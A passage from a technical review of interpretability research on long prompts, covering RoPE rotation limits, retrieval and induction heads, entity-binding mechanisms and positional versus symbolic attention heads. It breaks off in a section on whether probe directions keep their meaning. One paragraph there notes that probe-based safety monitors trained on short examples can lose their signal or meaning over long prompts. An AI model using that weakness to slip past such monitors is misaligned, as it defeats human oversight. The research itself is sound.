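The theorem gives an explicit length at which the limit is certain to apply if the other conditions hold. For Qwen3-8B's rotation speeds and the constants that Wu and colleagues use to check a related bound, that length is about 5 billion tokens. They also use a much smaller constant, chosen to match the behaviour of actual models, which would reduce the length to about 5 million tokens, but that constant hasn't been proven to work. The limit can apply at a shorter length if the head has to respond unusually strongly to a one-token shift, but for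 ordinary requirements the theorem doesn't rule out reliable attention at a million tokens.

### From one comparison to a whole model

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only one query and two keys in one head, with their content held fixed. This is a useful test for interpretability because it isolates the effect of rotation on a learned preference. But a model's earlier layers compute the query and keys separately for each prompt, and long-context training can change them. The model may learn to score the preferred key far enough above the other to outweigh the noise.

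The theorem also requires the same lead to serve both purposes, but the attention heads in known circuits have different roles. A previous-token head must respond to a one-token shift but hardly needs to compare the meanings of keys. A name mover must recognise the right name but does not need its exact distance, so it could rely on the slow pairs. If each head meets its own requirement, the circuit can work even if no single head meets both. Wu and colleagues consider heads with complementary roles a promising direction.

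Du and colleagues claim that real models with many heads and layers do not overcome the problem. According to a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, their proofs concern one head, and they tested whole models separately. The commenter predicts that models optimised for needle-in-a-haystack retrieval will inevitably struggle to return the *k*-th item of a list. Returning the *k*-th item is a reasonable test of position, but a model can fail it by counting badly, even if its attention distinguishes positions well.

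The word "inevitably" also looks too strong, because GPT-6 Astra scores high on MRCR near a million tokens, and that test also requires picking out one particular instance. The score shows that a system can largely avoid the predicted failure on this kind of task, though it doesn't refute the theory about heads.

### What rescaling the fast pairs achieved

Wu and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 task settings from nine benchmarks, with nominal lengths up to about 16,000 tokens. They recorded queries and keys while the models did the tasks, then calculated how the scores would change at other distances. Some of their other calculations cover distances up to 131,072 tokens. These also use vectors from shorter prompts, so they are evidence about rotation at that length but not about the queries a model would produce there.

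For each setting, they ranked the risk of reversal against the risk of insensitivity in the 5% of heads whose reliance on fast pairs varied most between tasks. Reasoning tasks mostly ranked as more prone to reversal, and retrieval with several keys as more prone to insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66.

They then changed the fast pairs in those heads without retraining. They weakened the pairs or stopped their rotation where reversal seemed the greater risk, and strengthened them where insensitivity seemed the greater risk. If nothing helped, they tried again with 10% of the heads. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

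These gains are less impressive than they sound. Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each setting and reported the best one on the same examples, with no held-out test, as they acknowledge. Most settings had 25 examples, so one extra right answer adds 4 points. Qwen's gain of 20 points came from counting objects in 16,000-token texts, where it went from one right answer to six. They also tested only changes in the direction suggested by their diagnosis, so the results do not show that the opposite change would have been worse.

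One failure is better evidence than many of the gains that fast and slow pairs do different jobs. In three settings, the model had to return the list item immediately before or after a target, which should depend on distinguishing nearby positions. The diagnosis nevertheless ranked these settings among Qwen's three most prone to reversal, so Wu and colleagues weakened the fast pairs. At the shortest length, accuracy fell from 50% to between 25% and 33%. At the middle length, it fell from 25% to zero when they halved the pairs' contribution or removed it. Each length had only 12 examples, but we would expect accuracy to fall if the model used the fast pairs to find the neighbouring item.

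The same method could test the heads in known circuits. A researcher could record the queries and keys of an induction head or a name mover on a short prompt, then calculate its scores at distances up to a million tokens using the extended model's rotation speeds, without running the model on a long input. This would show whether rotation alone, without dilution or changes in earlier layers, reverses the head's preference.

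## Retrieval heads: the strongest case that mechanisms carry over

Most interpretability research relies on short prompts, but retrieval heads were discovered using prompts of up to 50,000 tokens. These attention heads attend to the passage a question asks about and copy its tokens into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied semantic reversal) looked for these heads with the needle test, in which a model must recall one sentence planted in a long, unrelated text.

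### Scoring a head on a ten-token needle

The retrieval score measures where a head attends while the model writes its answer. A head copies a token if the largest of its attention weights falls on a token inside the needle and the model is about to write that same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g*<sub>h</sub> is the set of tokens that head *h* copies, the score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

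Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on sunny summer days" and each word is one token. As the model writes these ten words, the head's largest weight falls on the matching needle token seven times. It falls on the first token of the prompt twice. When the model writes "Park", it falls on the word "Park" in an unrelated sentence, which doesn't count because it is outside the needle. The head's score is 7/10, or 0.7.

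Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, combining three sets of questions, needles and background texts with 20 prompt lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 needle depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1.

The score depends only on which token gets the most attention weight, so it can stay high even when attention is diluted. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the right token at 1,000 tokens and 2% at 50,000 gets the maximum score at both lengths, as long as no other token gets more. All of a model's retrieval heads could therefore still qualify as retrieval heads in longer prompts while each contributed less and less to the answer.

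### Switching the heads off

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In each model, about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45 to 73% scored zero. *DeCoRe* (2024), which uses retrieval heads to reduce hallucination, reports a similar pattern, with just under 50 heads scoring at least 0.1 in every model examined.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's needle score dropped below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less damage. As they switched off more retrieval heads, the models first gave incomplete answers, apparently because the weaker heads could still retrieve fragments, and then invented answers. Intact models sometimes invented answers too, and in those cases their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When a model returned the wrong passage,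 the heads were active but attended to the wrong text.

The heads also matter outside needle tests. Removing them from a Mistral model lowered its score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Removing them had little effect on exam questions when the model answered directly, but lowered its scores considerably when it reasoned step by step, probably because each step has to refer back to the question.

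Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the ablation on newer models, with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced needle accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. A Qwen model showed the same contrast.

Bayram also zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads' queries and keys, which reduced recall from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions reduced it only to 98%. This fits the idea that heads which match content rely on RoPE's slow-rotating pairs of dimensions. RoPE extensions change those pairs the most, so if extending a model's context window damages any heads, retrieval heads are obvious candidates.

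### The same heads after long-context training

The evidence so far is that these heads mostly survive when developers adapt a model. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of heads in base models with those of the same heads in models derived from them. One pair was Llama 2 7B, trained for contexts of 4,096 tokens, and a version trained further for contexts of 80,000. In other pairs, the derived model had gone through chat training or become a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The scores in base and derived models had correlations above 0.8. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, so the method does not automatically produce high correlations.

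This is good evidence that the same heads handle retrieval after long-context training, which answers the objection that such training may lead the model to stop using an old circuit. It doesn't establish that the heads choose what to copy by the same steps, or that their queries and keys carry the same signals. Some weaker retrieval heads could also have appeared or disappeared without changing the correlation much, because most heads score near zero and a few strong ones largely determine it.

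In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) counted individual heads instead. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters on 4,096-token sequences, then on 262,144-token sequences. The table gives the number of retrieval heads, averaged over three training runs, for each head width (the number of dimensions in a head's queries and keys).

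| Head width | Before long-context training | After | Present both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 512 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Nearly every retrieval head survived training on sequences 64 times as long, and the models gained a few new ones. The models are small and have only a handful of retrieval heads each. Their position encoding was designed to work at both lengths without stretching, so the result does not rule out that extending RoPE would damage such heads. Tokui and colleagues had to rescale the attention scores at test time to measure the heads before long-context training.

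They then repeated the long-context training with every head's query, key, value and output matrices frozen. In the models with the widest heads, this still produced about three quarters of the improvement on RULER, the long-context benchmark. The gain must have come from other components, such as the embeddings and MLPs, which can change the information the heads receive. When the heads had a width of 128, as in the four models Bayram compared, freezing the matrices eliminated the gain. A retrieval head can therefore keep its role while much of the circuit around it changes, so a diagram of that circuit from before the training may be out of date even if it shows the right heads.

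### From 5,000 tokens to 128,000

Someone studying a single model instead wants to know whether the heads that retrieve at 2,000 tokens also retrieve at 500,000. The published scores can't be used to tell, because they are averages over all the lengths tested. Suppose one head copies 80% of the needle in prompts shorter than 25,000 tokens and nothing in longer ones, a second head does the opposite, and a third copies 40% at every length. All three would score about 0.4. Wu and colleagues report that the average settles after a few samples. This would be surprising if most heads behaved like the first two, but it is only indirect evidence that they don't.

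A training method provides a better test. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) identified retrieval heads with needle tests of at most 5,000 tokens. They then generated two answers to each of a set of ordinary chat requests, one from the intact model and one from the same model with its retrieval heads switched off, and trained the model to prefer the first. The requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495.

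Llama-3.1-8B improved at every length tested, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000, its HELMET benchmark score rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Training with other, randomly chosen heads switched off raised the score only to 47.2, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from the choice of heads. The targeted heads' retrieval scores rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the rest. Heads found at 5,000 tokens evidently still affect performance at 128,000.

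The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, switching off random heads during training gave a slightly better result than switching off retrieval heads (45.9 against 45.6). Ma and Okazaki suggest Qwen3 spreads retrieval over more heads, so the remaining heads can compensate for those switched off. The two answers are then too similar for the model to learn much from them. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means Qwen3 adds little to the case for a stable ranking.

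Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, tested transfer between lengths directly, using a different score. They measure how much attention the tokens of the question give to the relevant passages:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{(h)}_{tj},$$

where *q* is the set of tokens in the question, *D*\* is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and *a* is the attention weight in head *h*. The model doesn't have to write an answer. They took the 16 highest-scoring heads, used their attention to rank passages by relevance, and checked whether heads found at 32,000 tokens still worked in longer prompts. The last three columns give the quality of the ranking, with higher figures being better.

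| Model | Task | Test length | All heads | Heads found at 32K | Heads found at test length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions and claims | 128K | 56.5 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Memory of past chats | 128K | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions and claims | 64K | 17.4 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Memory of past chats | 64K | 67.1 | 77.9 | 77.0 |

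On the chat task, the heads found at 32,000 tokens did about as well as those found at the longer length. On the factual task, their advantage over using every head was about two thirds as large. The ranking therefore seems fairly stable over a two- to fourfold change in length, though searching again at the longer length could improve results somewhat.

These tests stop at about 125,000 tokens. Near a million tokens, the heads in Gollapudi and colleagues' small retriever rarely ranked the right document first, so they would probably fail the copying test as well. But that model was trained on far shorter inputs, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on inputs that long. Rosser and colleagues found different heads at different lengths when they searched reasoning traces, which is another reason not to assume that the ranking of heads stays fixed.

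### Finding the passage and copying it

The two scores pick out rather different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 copying heads, though this is still more than the one head that two random sets of 32 would share on average. The two top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Sampling noise explains only part of the difference, because when separate samples of the same data were scored the same way, their top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads.

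Switching off the top 32 query-focused heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Switching off the top 32 copying heads reduced it much less, even though Zhang and colleagues had used the needle test to identify those heads. Perhaps many heads can copy a passage once the model has located it, but fewer can locate it. If so, the original ablations found heads that are important for retrieval but missed some of the heads that retrieval depends on most.

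Other methods also select different heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads for ranking documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of its top eight are among the top eight from the needle test, and three are among the top eight query-focused heads. Bayram compared two needle-test detectors, one based on attention just before the answer and the other on attention while the model writes it. The two shared about 36% of their heads in Qwen and 64% in OLMo. To show that retrieval heads change with prompt length, a researcher has to use the same detector at both lengths, because a different detector may find different heads even if the length has no effect.

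The original score also counts only literal copying, so it misses heads that supply the facts for a paraphrase, a translation or an inference. Ma and Okazaki suspect that when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning text makes detection less accurate. The model may write the needle into its reasoning and then copy it from there. The head that reads this second copy would score zero because the copy lies outside the original needle.

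Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that copying heads transfer poorly between domains, but their own results are more mixed. When they used heads from Llama-3.1-8B to rank documents on a range of topics, copying heads scored 43.4, barely better than all heads together (42.8) but well above random heads (37.5). Query-focused heads scored 47.5. On the chat task, copying heads beat all heads together more clearly, 81.5 to 73.2.

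The copying rule seems to cause most of the shortfall. When Zhang and colleagues kept the artificial needle tests but selected heads with the query-focused score, the document-ranking result rose from 43.4 to 46.8, close to the 47.5 they got with realistic questions. The needle test may therefore identify retrieval heads better than its critics suggest, as long as the score doesn't require the model to repeat the text word for word. *DySCO* (2026), a decoding method for long contexts, uses query-focused heads because they generalise well to other domains and tasks.

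### Different heads for different tokens

Even with one detector and one prompt, the active heads change as the model writes. Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in the extended Llama 2 7B and 36 in a Yi model copied at least one token in every context tested. Weaker heads were active only for certain tokens or contexts. For example, one might help copy "eating a sandwich" and another "in Dolores Park".

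*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked these changes token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. Switching off whichever heads were active at each step did far more damage than switching off the same number from a fixed list of the strongest heads. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because the active heads are by definition the ones that have just found the right token.

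Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that a long fixed list contains most of the active heads, although the researchers conclude that it misses most of them. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads that are both active and on the list by the number that are either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell from 0.35 with the 20 strongest heads to 0.12 with the 100 strongest, which they take as evidence that most active heads are not on the list. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap cannot exceed 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. An overlap of 0.12 means that the list contains at least 95% of the active heads on average. The same calculation gives at least 89% in all five models they tested.

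The model seems to draw on different heads from a fairly stable pool. A claim that a particular head copied a particular token may not hold even for the next token, let alone in a prompt a thousand times as long. Claims about the whole pool are much more likely to carry over to longer prompts, though these experiments do not compare the pool at different lengths.

### Are retrieval heads just induction heads?

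Copying a needle often requires exactly what an induction head does. Once the model has written "sandwich", an induction head would attend to the word that followed "sandwich" earlier in the prompt, which is "in". Since the model is about to write "in", the head gets credit on the retrieval score too. In the ten-word example, an induction head could earn credit for every word except "eat", which begins the answer and so has no needle word before it to match.

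Matching a single token is ambiguous in a long text because common words recur so often. After the model writes "in", a head that matches only that token could attend to whatever followed any of hundreds of earlier occurrences. Matching more than one token would help. A replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, found some multi-token matching in two-layer models. When the researchers replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that matched single tokens, they recovered about 65% of the head's effect on the loss. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. A retrieval head might also use information from the question to choose among the matches.

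Wu and colleagues say that induction heads infer a pattern, whereas retrieval heads redirect information according to the context. Bayram similarly says that induction heads continue local repetition while retrieval heads copy a distant passage to answer a question, and that the two kinds need not be the same heads. But these are differences in what the model uses a head for, and a single head could serve both purposes.

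The best evidence of overlap comes from an attempt to save memory. In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched for heads that need the whole key-value cache by giving models 2,500 random tokens, repeated four times, with no question or needle. They kept the full cache for the 14% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour, plus the 1% that attended most to earlier copies of the current token.

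To check this choice, they let the selected heads attend to an entire document but limited the others to the most recent 4,000 tokens. The model scored 45.5% on questions about the document, compared with 46.9% when every head had full access. When randomly chosen heads had full access instead, it scored 40.7%, no better than when every head was limited (40.8%). The selected heads therefore provided about three quarters of the benefit of full access. The complete method, which also summarises the discarded tokens, cut the cache by about 70% with little loss of performance on contexts of 8,000 to 100,000 tokens.

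This suggests that many retrieval heads show some induction behaviour, but a selection of 15% is about three times as large as the usual set of retrieval heads and could include many heads that do not retrieve. With a stricter threshold, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, put an average weight of at least 0.3 on the right token in an induction test. That is close to the number of retrieval heads in similar models, but they may not be the same heads.

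These sets of heads probably overlap in part. Copying heads may largely be induction heads that also use the question to select the right match. Query-focused heads probably do something different, since their score depends on where they attend while the model reads the question, before it has written any of the passage. Computing all three scores for every head in one model, at several lengths, would show how much the sets overlap. If copying and induction heads overlap heavily, the long-context evidence for retrieval heads also supports induction, the best-known mechanism from short prompts.

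## Picking the right item when the prompt holds many

A needle test has only one relevant sentence, but many real prompts contain hundreds of facts of the same kind, such as log entries showing which user opened which file. The model has to keep track of which items belong together, which researchers call binding. If a prompt contains "Ann likes tea, Bob likes jam" and the question is what Bob likes, the model must find the item paired with Bob, not just any food or drink. It can't have learned this pairing in training, so it must record the pairing in its internal states as it processes the text.

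### Two pairs and a place in the order

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how a model tracks which items belong together, mainly in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using prompts that pair two people with two countries. They proposed that the model adds the same mark to both members of a pair, then answers a question about a person by finding the country with the matching mark. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two pairs' marks and used it to swap the marks on the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3% because the model now matched each person with the wrong country. Swapping the marks on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

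They also changed the position encoding so that the two people, or the two countries, swapped token positions but kept their marks, and the answers barely changed. In this line of research, "positional" therefore refers to a pair's place in the order (first, second and so on), not its distance in tokens. The model may still use token positions when it creates the marks, which this experiment didn't test.

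Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in more detail, in models of up to 405 billion parameters. Applied to Ann and Bob, the process is roughly this:

1. As the model processes the pairs, it stores at "jam" a mark for jam's place in the order, along with a mark for Bob's.
2. At the end of the question, it uses Bob's mark to retrieve the mark for jam's place, "second".
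3. Attention heads at the last token look for the item marked "second" and copy "jam".

Each story had two characters, each filling a container with a drink. The researchers replaced the last token's state in one story with its state from a second story, which had the characters in reverse order and different drinks. In the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, this made the model name the other drink from the first story, which was the right answer to neither story. In later layers, it made the model name the second story's answer. The middle layers must therefore carry a position in the order, which the model later replaces with the drink.

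### Three signals and a patch that separates them

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether this account survives when the prompt has more than two or three pairs. They compared three possible mechanisms, each defined by the single piece of information that the model carries to the last token:

- The positional mechanism carries the place of the group that the question is about, and returns the item at that place.
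- The lexical mechanism carries the name in the question ("Bob") and returns the item bound to that name.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer's own token and follows it back to that token.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only runs backwards. In "Bob likes jam", the model processes "Bob" before it reaches "jam", so it can't store "jam" at "Bob". It can instead store a pointer to "Bob" at "jam". When "jam" appears again in the question "Who likes jam?", the model can retrieve that pointer and use it to find "Bob".

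In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them give different answers by copying the last token's state from one prompt into another, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

| | Prompt that receives the state | Prompt that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, in order | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea |
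| Question | What does Tim like? | What does Ann like? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

If the copied state carries Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", because Ann came second in the prompt the state was copied from and jam is second in the prompt it was copied into. If the state carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch does nothing, the answer should stay "tea".

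The model could also have answered "pie" because the patch carried over the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the answer in the supplying prompt to a word that wasn't in the receiving prompt, such as "cod". Patching the chosen layer didn't make the model say the new word, but patching the next layer did. So at the chosen layer, the state held a pointer that had nothing to refer to in the receiving prompt.

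### Twenty groups instead of two

The test covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of them did all ten. The prompts contained up to 20 groups of two or three items each.

With 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the copied place was at the beginning or end of the list. When it was in the middle, the mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the copied place, as if the positional signal gave only an approximate location. The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper and raised the logit of a single item. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item in a group, and more on the lexical one when it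 asked for the last.

The 20% figure describes which signal the model followed when the researchers made the signals conflict, not how accurate the model was. When they made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the item that both indicated. An imprecise positional signal can still help the model if another signal identifies the exact item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the mixture as an equation. If the three signals point to groups *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub>, the predicted logit of the item in group *i* is

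$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional group, and its width σ depends on that group's place in the list. The other two terms each add a fitted weight to one group and nothing to the rest. The researchers fitted the equation to Gemma 2 2B's average output for most of the 8,000 possible combinations of where the signals point, then tested it on held-out combinations.

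On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the combined equation scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for the earlier view that the model uses only position. This comparison understates how well position alone can do, because the version tested puts all the probability on one group, and even an equal guess across all 20 groups scores 0.50. A positional term with the bell curve but no other signal averages about 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from spreading probability over nearby positions, and the rest from adding the lexical and reflexive signals. The weights are specific to 20 groups, and the equation doesn't give weights for 200.

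### More items and more tokens

A list of 20 pairs is also longer than a list of three, so either the extra items or the extra tokens could have weakened the positional signal. To separate these effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results stayed close to those without padding. The extra items therefore weakened the signal, at least over this range. But 20 statements like "the pen is in box A" take up only about 150 tokens, so the test shows little about long prompts.

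Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B kept the number of items fixed and added up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. The mixture changed little when the prompt became ten times as long. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism accounted for fewer answers, the positional mechanism accounted for slightly more, and slightly more answers were scattered around the copied place. The scatter also widened. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for groups in the first half of the list, except the first group.

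Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weakening lexical signal and a noisier positional one could explain why models lose information in the middle of long prompts. The model's design may also contribute. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists half of Gemma 2's layers as attending only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. When the model processes the question, those layers can't attend to groups in the first half of a 10,000-token prompt.

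Adding items to a prompt causes different problems from adding tokens. Each new item is a competitor that resembles the right answer, and it makes the order harder to track. Filler mainly adds distance and dilution. Most short-prompt studies use few items and few tokens, and a needle test increases only the tokens. A million-token code repository has many of both, with thousands of similar assignments spread over long distances, so neither a long needle test nor a list of 20 pairs represents it well.

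### Models that encode position in only some layers

The mixture also depends on the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching test on 22 open models, with 20 groups in each prompt. Thirteen use RoPE the same way in every layer. The other nine vary position encoding between layers, for example by using RoPE in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and no position encoding in some or all of the layers that attend to the whole prompt. A layer without position encoding can still get some information about order, because each token attends only to earlier ones.

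The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. It was highest in Qwen2.5 72B, at 1.85, and lowest in Gemma 4 2B, at 0.28.

This split is less clean than it looks. Seven of the nine hybrids are Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 models, which may share other features. The ratio also leaves out answers that fit none of the mechanisms, which were 41% of the total for SmolLM3, a hybrid. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such answers cluster around the positional group in the models they tested. Counting them all as positional would overcount that group, but it would put SmolLM3 above three of the models with uniform RoPE.

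Better evidence comes from three small models (665 million parameters each) that another team had trained with the same settings except for their attention layers. The table gives results for the versions trained on 16,000-token sequences. For the models in the last two columns, half the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens.

| | RoPE, all layers global | RoPE, half the layers local | RoPE in local layers only |
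|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe accuracy for an item's place in the order | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe accuracy for the object paired with it | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| RULER, all tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| RULER, returning several values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Choosing one key of four, no shared words | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
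| Choosing one key of four, two shared words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |

Limiting the attention span alone did not reduce reliance on position, but limiting it and removing RoPE from the global layers did. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model with both changes has trouble forming a consistent order, because its layers with position encoding attend to only 128 tokens and its global layers have no position encoding. The probe results fit this explanation, although the probe's score of 82.7% is still far above the 5% expected by chance. They don't establish that the weaker order information causes the drop in reliance on position.

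The model that relied least on place did much better when it had to return several values, but worse when it had to choose between similar keys. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to the shift in mechanism, but the evidence is weaker for similar keys. After further training on 32,000-token sequences, the model with local layers and RoPE throughout had almost the same ratio as the fully global one (0.27 and 0.26). Yet when keys shared two words, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 82.6% for the global model and 46.8% for the one with RoPE only in local layers. Most of the drop therefore occurred without a shift in mechanism. Enouen and Galhotra reply that the model with local layers and RoPE throughout failed differently, since about half of its errors were not values from the prompt and were mostly repetitive text. It is also unclear why looking up an item by place would help a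 model choose between similar keys, since it must match the key in the question before it can know the key's place.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Enouen and Galhotra cite work that found that attention heads that match content work better on longer prompts than heads that rely on position. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define the two types by swapping the internal states of earlier tokens. A head is positional on a prompt if each position keeps its attention score after the swap, and symbolic if the scores move with the states. They prove that a head can be nearly positional and nearly symbolic at once only if it gives all the earlier tokens nearly equal scores.

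"Positional" has a different meaning here from the one in *Mixing Mechanisms*. A head that attends to the item marked "second" is symbolic by this definition, because the mark is part of the token's state and moves with it. Symbolic heads could therefore do the last step of a lookup that is positional in the *Mixing Mechanisms* sense. On a prompt with 256 pairs of names and colours, Urrutia and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's early heads were mostly positional and its later heads mostly symbolic. This would make sense if early heads help establish the order and later ones match the resulting marks, but the experiment didn't test that.

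Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained small models with one head per layer on two tasks that differ mainly in what a head has to find. In the number task, the model must go back a given number of tokens, while in the letter task it must go to the earlier pair identified by a given letter. Each task took up to four such steps. They then lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant symbols. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length, but the models could hardly do the number task beyond the original length.

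Their explanation concerns the gap between the highest attention score and the runner-up. In an idealised head with one rotation speed, a positional head has to fit a separate direction for each of *n* positions around a circle, so its gap is at most

$$\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}.$$

This limit is 0.077 at 16 tokens and 0.002 at 100 tokens. A symbolic head only has to separate the letters of the alphabet, and their number doesn't grow with the prompt. With eight letters and the slow rotation speed from Urrutia and colleagues' example, the corresponding limit falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. The comparison explains the direction of the result but not the exact lengths, because the same formula would reduce the symbolic gap to zero at about 290 tokens, where the trained model still did well.

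They also tried one-step versions of the tasks on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These models may use quite different mechanisms, and the test measured only their answers. Longer sequences also contained more items to choose from, so the decline on the letter task could come from either the length or the number of items.

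### A new mechanism, or one that small prompts concealed?

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are probably present even in prompts with only two pairs. In those prompts, every item is either first or last, where the positional signal is strongest. In the two models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested with every number of groups from 3 to 20, the signal was always weaker in the middle, and it weakened further there as they added groups. If the models had switched to a new mechanism at some size, the change would more likely have been sudden.

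Earlier studies also missed the reflexive mechanism because of the questions they asked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that Feng and Steinhardt, like Prakash and colleagues, asked only for the last item in each group, and the model makes little use of the mechanism there. Asking "Who likes jam?" could have revealed it even in a prompt with only two pairs.

The early experiments were right about the prompts they used. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the marks on one side of the pairs, the model followed the marks nearly every time, so any lexical signal must have been too weak to override them. But these results don't show that models find bound items by position in general. An auditor who assumed they did would read the model correctly at the ends of a list of 20 and mostly misread it in the middle, even though the weights and available mechanisms had not changed.

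This conclusion covers lists of up to 20 groups, and models could use a different mechanism when there are thousands. GPT-6 Astra's score on MRCR, the test of repeated requests in a long conversation, is a reason to keep that possibility open. A model can't distinguish identical requests by matching content, so GPT-6 Astra must track their order somehow to score as well as it does near a million tokens. It may represent position much more precisely than the models studied here, or it may count the requests while it reasons.

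## Whether internal directions keep their meaning, and whether probes still find them

In the binding experiments, researchers used probes to read an item's place in a list from a model's internal states. Some safety monitors work the same way, using a direction learned from short examples of harmful and harmless requests. Such a probe can fail on a long prompt because the direction's meaning has changed, or because the signal is lost among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. A better formula for combining the scores of different tokens may be enough to recover a lost signal, but it won't help if the direction's meaning has changed.

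### A truth direction that reverses in three exchanges

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions keep their meaning, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No", and recorded its internal state as it processed that word. Supplying the answer let them see how the model represents answers it would not have given.

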